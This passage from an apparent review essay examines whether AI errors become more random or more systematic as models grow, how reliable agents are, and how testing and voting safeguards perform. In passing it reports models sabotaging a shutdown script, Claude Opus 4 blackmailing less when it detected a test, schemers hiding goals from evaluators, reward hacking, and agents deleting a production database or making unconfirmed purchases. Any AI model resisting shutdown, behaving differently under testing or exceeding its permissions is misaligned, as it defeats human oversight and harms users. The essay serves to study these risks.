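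Averaging is a simple way to reduce random errors when a model only has to give an answer. If a program averages E independent answers, the variance falls to 1/E of its original value and the bias stays the same. With a bias² of 1 and a variance of 3, error-incoherence is 0.75 for a single answer, 0.5 for an average of three and 0.09 for an average of thirty. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the 1/E rule with o4-mini, using 320 answers to each GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time. They caution that averaging is impractical for agents whose actions can't be reversed.

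### Larger models and the arithmetic of the score

The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long a large Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random than smaller models' errors on the easier questions, but more random on the hardest. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar tendency on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

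The "Hot Mess" paper's abstract emphasized the cases in which larger models were "more incoherent". RobertM (2026) called this selective in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong. RobertM pointed out that Gemma 3's errors became less random as the model got larger in four of the five groups of questions, and only slightly more random in the fifth. RobertM at first overstated the opposite case, writing that larger models were more coherent in almost every experiment, but corrected this after a reader, David Johnston, objected.

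Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three experimental settings showed a robust link between intelligence and random error. But those two were the 2023 survey and the synthetic task, and neither measured how the errors of working language models change with size. The third setting did, and its results were mixed. RobertM's argument is stronger, and Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship as inconsistent in their blog post.

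Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, identified a deeper problem with the comparison. In the tests of model size, each run gave a single letter instead of a set of probabilities. Graham and colleagues invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question and scored them with the original code. A set with eight right answers and one wrong one had an error-incoherence of 1, while a set with the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scored only 0.125. An even split among the three options scored 0.94, slightly less than the 0.997 for a set with the right answer four times, one wrong answer three times and the other twice.

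When answers are single letters, the central forecast is almost entirely the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and almost all the error counts as variance. Graham and colleagues consider it absurd that a model which is right eight times out of nine should get the maximum incoherence score. The word "incoherent" makes the score sound wrong, but it is defensible for a single question because all of that model's errors are lapses that a fresh attempt would usually fix.

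Combining many questions into one score causes another problem. The overall error-incoherence score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time to five questions, and gets each of the other five wrong three times out of ten. It therefore has 15 answers that differ from its most common ones and 65 wrong answers, for a score of 0.23. A larger model gets the first five questions right every time and each of the others wrong once in ten attempts. It has 5 differing answers and 5 wrong ones, for a score of 1. The larger model departs from its most common answers a third as often as the small one, but its error-incoherence is more than four times as high.

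Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original data, such as how often two answers to the same question differ. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA. These findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can vary less overall while chance accounts for a larger share of its remaining errors. But anyone who used the larger models would find them more consistent, although the abstract seems to imply the opposite.

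The same arithmetic can't easily explain the finding about length. Error-incoherence rose on the questions where models reasoned for longer, even though models were less accurate on those questions and lower accuracy tends to reduce the score.

### Networks trained to imitate an optimizer

For the synthetic task, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks with a known goal, to see whether a network first learns what to aim for or how to get there reliably. The goal was the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables:

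f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here b is the lowest point, and the matrix A determines how steep the bowl is in each direction. An ordinary optimization program took 4,096 fixed-length steps downhill from each of 20,000 starting points. Networks with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters learned to predict the program's next step. Each network then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, with each step beginning where the previous one ended.

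Larger networks followed the correct path for longer, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

Unlike the swerving van's variance, this variance is between starting points. The networks always chose the most likely next digit, so a second run from the same starting point would have ended in the same place. The experiment shows that even large networks ended up in different places depending on where they began, but it doesn't show that chance affected them.

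RobertM objects that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal, and that the result therefore provides almost no evidence about misaligned superintelligence. Johnston considers the result some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimizers, but says it's an open question how strong that evidence is. The evidence seems weak, because the networks saw examples of only one goal. The CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level because its training fitted two goals equally well. The synthetic task offered no second goal, so it couldn't show how often a network would learn the wrong one.

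Sohl-Dickstein defends small experiments by arguing that scaling laws, which relate a model's size to its error, have often held from toy systems up to intelligent models. He expects such measurements to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments can. This is a good reason to run the experiments, but the scaling laws he has in mind concern total error, and nobody has shown that the split between bias and variance follows an equally dependable trend. In the language models he and his colleagues tested, whether variance's share of the error rose or fell with model size depended on the difficulty of the questions.

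Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that each piece of text it produces affects what it does next, and that only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed goal. RobertM replies by quoting Claude Opus 4.5's answer that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that training doesn't pick systems at random. Sohl-Dickstein agrees, and says his point is that developers have to work hard for every useful property. If so, the argument applies equally to optimizing well and to having the right goal, and gives no reason to expect developers to achieve one before the other.

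### Two sources of bias

A systematic error can arise because a model failed to learn its training objective or because the objective was wrong. Hägele and colleagues write this as

bias = departure from the training objective + error in the training objective

The CoinRun agent departed from its objective, even though its reward correctly described what the designers wanted. The simulated car that stopped on the slip road did exactly what it was rewarded for, so the error was in the objective.

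More capable models should have less variance and depart less from their objectives, since training reduces both. Training doesn't correct flaws in the objective, because it optimizes for the objective as given. Suppose variance contributes 6 units of error, departure from the objective 3, and flaws in the objective 1. If better training cuts the first two to a tenth, they contribute 0.6 and 0.3, while the flaws still contribute 1. Total error falls from 10 to 1.9, but more than half of it now comes from flaws in the objective, and error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, drops from 0.6 to about 0.32.

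This is why the researchers expect most errors to come from the objective when developers choose it badly. They believe their own tasks had almost no such errors, because they really did want a correct letter or a passed test. Their experiments therefore provide little evidence about reward hacking, where the objective is the problem. They conclude that reward hacking and badly specified goals deserve relatively more research. RobertM objects that this conclusion rests on the disputed claim about model size. But the reasoning about training holds whether or not larger models make more random errors.

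### What error-incoherence leaves out

RobertM asks whether anyone should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is about 0.999, but this is a ratio and doesn't measure how much harm the model could do. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, so it counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model but answers that high error-incoherence would still be much better, because a model's unintended goals would then vary from one run to the next. Consistent wrong goals are more dangerous than inconsistent ones if everything else is equal, but the total error and the harm from each mistake also matter, and these are rarely equal. The revised blog post states that the measure is separate from how much error a model makes.

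RobertM complains that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well until they have a chance to pursue goals of their own. Sohl-Dickstein replies that a schemer fits the framework as a case of bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. He is right about the definition, but RobertM notes in the comments that a schemer would look friendly, though perhaps "incoherent", while people were measuring it. A model that answers science questions honestly and reveals its goal only once it has access to a company's servers would add nothing to the bias measured on GPQA. The safety questions don't solve this problem, because they record a model's descriptions of itself. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge in their revised post that needing well-defined targets limits what they can measure about hidden objectives.

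Johnston makes the best case that the results matter anyway. Many people who worry about misalignment expect that as models improve, their skill will carry over to new situations better than their good intentions do. Such a model would usually know how to reach its wrong goal, so it would fail consistently. If very capable models with low bias and high variance turn out to be common, that counts against this expectation. Johnston himself calls the paper's evidence extremely weak. The inference also works only on tasks where a wrong goal would show, and the paper included hardly any of these.

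Another reader objected that choosing at random is sometimes the best strategy. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and someone who measured the variation in the player's moves might call them incoherent. The objection is sound when researchers measure moves, but it doesn't affect the experiments, because a multiple-choice question has one right answer and an agent gains nothing by varying it. For agents in competitive settings, researchers would have to measure variation in results. Deep Blue, for example, won predictably even though its moves were hard to predict.

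The critics were most clearly right about the name. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is confused or works against itself, but the paper used the word to mean only that errors differed between runs. An agent that chose a new harmful goal on every run and pursued it brilliantly could score close to 1 for incoherence. A co-author conceded in the comments that the term had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The co-author added that the team had not studied how many errors models make, or whether the errors within a single run are related.

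In the abstract for the ICLR conference, Hägele and colleagues wrote that the longer models reason and act, "the more incoherent they become". The later abstract says this only of the models' failures, and replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the blog post, which he said the team had put together much more hastily than the paper. The revisions address the ambiguity about what the researchers measured, but the later abstract still suggests a future in which AI systems sometimes cause industrial accidents but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. That claim goes well beyond the multiple-choice questions and software repairs they studied.

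### Ambiguity and indifference

A sensible model may also give different answers to the same question. Graham and colleagues identify two common reasons, which most studies of consistency don't separate from real confusion.

An AI agent may fail because its instructions are ambiguous. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish found that reasoning models often sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a series of problems, although their instructions said to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation. But when Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over the task, the resistance largely disappeared. The models had apparently been interpreting an unclear instruction in different ways.

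Or the model may have no preference. When researchers forced models to choose which country's citizens to save, the models chose some countries more often than others, as if they valued those nationalities slightly more. But when Khan and colleagues (2025) added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. When a model without a preference has to name a country, trivial associations may decide which one it names.

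Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions with a single clear meaning and either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. In one, a user who has had four beers wants to be told it's fine to drive home. Others ask what tools the model has, or what it would do if it could copy itself beyond its developers' control. The answers are open-ended, so a model can answer that a question is unclear, and giving that answer every time counts as one position.

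They asked each model every question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the answers into groups that contradict one another. The score is the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. The number e^H can be read as the number of positions the model holds. If the answers divide evenly between two positions, it is 2. If 19 answers agree and one contradicts them, it is about 1.2.

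Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o Mini to Claude Fable 5, had an average H of 0.06, or about 1.06 positions per question. Each model gave 20 compatible answers to 71% to 94% of the questions. So these models rarely contradict themselves when the questions leave little room for ambiguity or indifference. Some of the inconsistency in earlier studies may therefore have come from the questions.

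### Narrowly fine-tuned models

The same test gave very different results for models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. In earlier experiments, researchers had fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a smaller set of examples) to have one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without mentioning it. The models then began to express malicious views on many other subjects. Researchers study such models as stand-ins for dangerous AI.

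Graham and colleagues tested several of these models, all built on GPT-4.1. The one trained on insecure code had an average H of 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 positions per question. When they asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible accounts of itself. Another model was trained on harmless-looking facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and earlier researchers had reported that it took on his persona. It often answered as Hitler when asked "Who are you?", but it was just as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" It therefore seems to have learned to mention Hitler rather than to take on his persona.

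Some of this inconsistency may reflect lost ability. On a test of school mathematics, the insecure-code model scored 16 percentage points lower than GPT-4.1, and a model trained to exploit flawed measures scored 20 points lower. But the Hitler model lost no mathematical ability and was still inconsistent. Including more detailed reasoning in the training examples reduced the inconsistency somewhat. For two models trained on politically slanted economics answers, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored normal consistency, though the researchers ran only a few such trials.

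These models often give harmful answers, but that doesn't show whether they have a goal. A model that says it wants power in one answer and claims to protect people in the next may be dangerous to rely on, but it is a poor stand-in for an agent that would work steadily towards power. Findings about how to detect or correct these models may not apply to systems that competently pursue a wrong goal.

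The low scores of ordinary models are also limited evidence. Graham and colleagues chose the questions, and admit that what they count as a clear-cut answer overlaps with what companies train their models to say. Twenty answers are too few to reveal a contradiction that occurs once in a thousand. The judge's groupings seem dependable, since a smaller model agreed with it 92% of the time about whether a set of answers contained any contradiction. But a model can be consistently wrong and still score perfectly. The test also used only single answers, without tools or long tasks, so a model that holds one position in conversation might still act differently from one run to the next on tasks that take hours.

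## Do AI agents become more reliable as they become more capable?

An agent's capability is how hard a task it can complete, and its reliability is how consistently it performs across repeated runs and small changes in conditions. Tasks that take hours require both, because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

### Small error rates over long tasks

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ.

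| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can take ten times as many steps with almost the same chance of success. If customers respond to this improvement by setting tasks ten times as long, about the same share of tasks will fail as before.

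The calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice their mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 5% of its steps wrong but repairs 99% of those errors before they matter. Only one step in 2,000 then leaves a lasting error, and the agent completes 95% of its 100-step tasks. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong and repairs none of them completes 37%. Coding agents can repair their errors because they can run a program, read the error message and try again. Repair is harder when nothing reveals the mistake, and it may be impossible when the agent has deleted something by mistake.

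The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so it is too optimistic if one error makes the next more likely.

### Drifting off the usual path

*Capable but Unreliable* looks for that effect in the records of 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. The tasks took about 20 rounds of tool use on average, in software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Models failed all three attempts in 65% of the model-task pairs, succeeded every time in 12.5%, and had mixed results in 22.5%. So in nearly two-thirds of the pairs where a model succeeded at least once, it also failed at least once.

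The study defines the usual path for each task as the set of tools used in more than half of the successful runs. It scores a run by dividing the number of tools the run shares with this set by the number that appear in either. If the usual set has five tools, and a run uses four of them plus one other, the score is 4/6, or 0.67. When a model had mixed results on a task, its successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than its failed ones. The difference was not detectable in the first half of the runs and became clear only about three-quarters of the way through. After a call to a tool outside the usual set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, which more than doubled the normal rate.

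The study concludes that drifting off the path causes failure, but its data would also fit agents drifting because they are already failing. An agent that types a wrong date may already be heading for failure, and may then try unusual tools because its results look odd. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task rules out differences in ability and difficulty, but not chance differences in what the agent types into each tool.

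For some practical purposes, the order doesn't matter. The study estimates that stopping and restarting the third of runs furthest from the usual path at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 percentage points. This requires a record of earlier successes at the same task, and work that can be safely undone.

### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its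 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was. They calculated twelve metrics in four groups from the results.

| Group | What the metrics measure | Newer models compared with older ones |
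|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same | Little improvement |
| Robustness (3) | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the instructions | Most models near the maximum on the first two; modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines both | Confidence matches much better, but on GAIA it separates successes from failures no better |
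| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Far fewer violations |

An overall score, which averages the first three groups, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA over 24 months of model releases, although the models became substantially more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's more structured customer-service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. Even with random sampling switched off where possible, agents often failed at tasks they had solved on another run. Small rounding differences and server load can change what a model writes.

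How much this finding means depends on how the metrics work. For each task, outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Below one half the score rises again, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, since they wanted a measure that doesn't simply repeat the accuracy score, and a firm can keep an agent away from tasks it is known to fail.

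But the consistency score can fall when an agent improves. Suppose an old agent solves three of ten refund problems every time and fails the other seven every time. Its accuracy is 30% and its consistency is 1. A new agent solves the same three every time and each of the others nine times in ten. Any airline would prefer the new agent, because its accuracy is 93%, but its consistency is only 0.75.

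The formula may therefore explain a surprising result in the study, that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. Small models may also be consistent because they fail more of the tasks every time. The overall score also had limited room to rise, because most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics.

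These objections don't explain all the findings. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones at assigning lower confidence to their failures than to their successes. A firm that has people check only the answers an agent is unsure about would therefore miss more of the agent's mistakes. Many models also remained sensitive to rewording, even though they coped well when tools failed.

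Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. They accept that this is true of a model that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from that and that researchers keep writing harder tests. Two agents might each complete 90% of their tasks but fail in different ways. One might always fail the same tenth, which a firm could give to its employees. The other might fail a different tenth each time, so people would have to check all its work. This is a good reason to measure reliability separately from capability, but it doesn't show that an agent's reliability on any particular task stays low as capability grows.

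### Easy questions, answered right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google tested consistency on questions that most people find easy. They wrote 544 prompts in groups of four closely related versions. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose the original question in each group from ones that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the error rates are higher than they would be for easy questions in general.

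The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related versions. Much of this drop comes from small error rates compounding over several answers. A model that is right 96% to 98% of the time would give four independent right answers in a row in 85% to 92% of cases, and the five models' scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with those than with text.

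In a sample of 12 models that included cheaper, faster ones, every model solved at least 98.5% of the groups at least once in four tries, but their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score. Astra, the most reliable model on these questions, is also one of the two that lead the capability index of the research group Epoch AI.

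### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete by the time a skilled person needs for them. It has an agent attempt each task six times, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%, called time horizons. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Tasks therefore had to be less than a fifth as long for it to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%.

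If GPT-5 had run the same risk of a fatal error in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. Its actual 80% horizon was lower, which makes sense because tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing each task. A user who knew which tasks the agent always completes could rely on it for those.

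Many jobs require a success rate above 80%. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute. This extrapolation is very rough, but it gives an idea of how much shorter tasks must be when a job leaves little room for failure.

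Newer models have much longer horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR later warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks, and its staff have since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes progress as fast and increasingly hard to measure.

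METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. If so, reliability on tasks of a fixed length is improving quickly. The 80% horizon has to grow about 5.5-fold, or about two and a half doublings, to reach the task length that GPT-5 could complete half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a doubling every four months, and at that pace the growth would take about ten months. At the slower long-run pace that Cotra describes, a little less than two doublings a year, it would take 15 months or more.

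Such estimates depend more on the trend than on any single horizon, and the trend is more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Equal multiplications of the horizon also may not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours therefore takes much more improvement than one from three minutes to 30. GPT-5's 80% horizon was within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small gain in ability can lengthen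 the horizon greatly.

### Unreliable agents with wide authority

In July 2025, an AI assistant made by the coding company Replit deleted a production database, the live data that a working service depends on, despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues cite this case and another in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, bought something without the user's confirmation.

A benchmark would probably not have revealed the danger. Suppose an agent destroys something valuable once in every 10,000 tasks. Running GAIA's 165 tasks five times would give 825 attempts, with an 8% chance of at least one such event. A company that gave the agent 1,000 tasks a day would suffer one about every ten days. Neither incident shows whether the error was random, since finding out would require repeating the same situation many times.

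Averages can also hide how serious a rare failure is. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

with a severity of 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a serious violation in 1%. For a company, losing its database could easily be thousands of times worse than a minor slip. The researchers recognize the general problem and keep safety out of their overall score so that good averages elsewhere can't conceal a rare disaster.

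The same error rate can be harmless or ruinous depending on whether someone checks the agent's output before it takes effect. A programmer who reads each command before running it can reject a mistaken deletion in a few seconds. Rabanser and colleagues think this kind of review explains why coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability. They argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it acts alone.

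### Is reliability catching up?

The case that reliability is catching up rests on comparisons on the same task. METR's 80% horizon has kept pace with its 50% horizon, the newest models break far fewer rules on τ-bench, and GPT-6.2 Astra answers easy questions much more consistently than weaker models do. Graham and colleagues also found that larger language models vary less between attempts at the same multiple-choice question. Rabanser and colleagues found a flat trend on GAIA, but this is weaker counterevidence than it looks, because their consistency score can fall when an agent improves.

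Agents look less reliable on difficult work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven recent models on expert-written programming tasks in unfamiliar software, with five runs each. Models earned full marks on every run in only 26 of 699 combinations of model and task, and earned nothing on every run in 14. On 80 tasks, no model earned full marks all five times. Many of these failures are probably repeatable, since the scoring gives partial credit and an agent can miss the same requirement each time. On the hardest task, all seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%. Even so, a firm that needs complete, correct work on every attempt could rarely have relied on these agents.

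Agents also do worse on AI companies' own work than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete with 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with estimates on METR's scale, which Naam derived from the models' scores on other benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of task. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, because they come with full instructions and a program can check the result. Naam also finds that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. With a constant gap of 33 times, agents would reach today's benchmark horizons on real work after five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every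 four months.

Some shortfalls have little to do with consistency. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks taken from Epoch's own work. Newsroom America reports that models designed AI evaluations for METR's staff, who didn't consider any of them useful. Running a model again won't help much if it can't yet judge what makes an evaluation useful.

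The evidence is consistent if agents are becoming more reliable at any given task while people keep giving them harder ones. Users may then see almost the same share of tasks fail, and the number of failures may grow. For example, a firm whose agent does 1,000 tasks a month and fails at one in 100 has ten failures a month. If the firm gives a better agent 20,000 tasks a month, and that agent fails at one in 1,000, the firm has twenty.

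## Which safeguards work against each danger?

A valid certificate limits the harm from both erratic controllers and those that competently pursue wrong goals. Nobody can yet write one for an agent that works on the open internet, so companies depend on other safeguards. Some of these reduce only one danger, and a few reduce one by increasing the other.

### Testing and the rule of three

Suppose an office agent completes 3,000 test tasks without destroying anything valuable. If each task has a probability F of ending in such a loss, the chance of getting through n tasks without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, or about e^(−nF). This falls to 5% when nF reaches 3. So after n trials without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about

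3 / n

By the rule of three, the office agent's test results are compatible with a loss rate of up to one in 1,000 tasks. If the firm then gives it 20,000 tasks a month, that could mean up to 20 losses a month.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. The rate for 2025 was 1.10, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, so the distance is now about 273 million miles. A single death along the way would raise that to about 430 million. The required distance also grows as human driving gets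 safer. It would be about 303 million miles at the rate of 0.99 that NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates for the first quarter of 2026.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. At Waymo's 2025 pace of two million miles a week, a fleet would take a little over two and a half years to drive the 273 million miles needed to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is better takes much longer. If its true death rate were 20% lower, it would need more than 11 billion miles, or over a century at Waymo's pace, for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Roughly a tenth of that distance would be enough if the cars had half as many deaths per mile as human drivers. Strictly speaking, each software update also restarts the count,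 since it can bring new faults, as Waymo's school-bus update did.

Aviation regulators set a stricter standard and want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of faultless testing, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish reliability this high.

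Repeated trials measure random errors well but are a poor way to find systematic ones. The pavement van passes every test on an empty road, however many times the firm repeats it. To find the fault, the firm has to include a traffic jam in its tests. The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions in use and that the controller behaves the same way in the trials and in use.

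A capable model can break the second assumption if it detects that it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much less often when its output stated that it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the bound applies only to its behaviour in tests. Retraining a model until it passes can make the problem worse, because the training may reward it for detecting tests as well as for behaving properly.

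### Several versions and a vote

Engineers who can't make one controller reliable enough sometimes run three and follow the majority. If each errs on one decision in 1,000 and the errors are independent, two or more will err together on about three decisions in a million. If the errors come from a fault that all three share, they will err together on one decision in 1,000, and voting won't reduce the error rate. Identical copies share every software fault. The nuclear industry's established defence against shared faults is to use different designs, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating safety-critical engineering.

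Different designs can still have the same faults. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether people who work separately make independent mistakes. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

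Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their errors were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180° as well as when it is zero. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so the difficulty of the problem is a more likely cause than a shared teacher. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that it didn't mean voting was useless.

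Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests were written in three programming languages by agents from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 such failures would be expected if their errors were independent. Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

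Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The rest must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program, so voting typically didn't help in those groups.

Language models have the same weakness, and it grows as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models had more similar errors, even if different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models after correcting for the agreement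 that accuracy alone produces. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so the trend may be weaker or stronger in the long tasks that agents do.

The similarity limits what a vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all missed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of choosing among their answers could have got those problems right. But the figure rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a mistake shared by every model.

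These results matter for firms that have one model check another's work. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies when they acted as judges, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and one with freely downloadable weights. A weaker checker can therefore add independent evidence, although including it doesn't always make a vote more accurate.

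Voting, much like averaging answers, removes random errors and leaves systematic ones. It can also turn a random error into a systematic one. Suppose an agent takes a harmful short cut on 60% of its runs. If a firm plans each job 101 times and follows the majority, the short cut will win about 98% of the time, making the agent far more consistent but also more harmful.

### A simple backup controller

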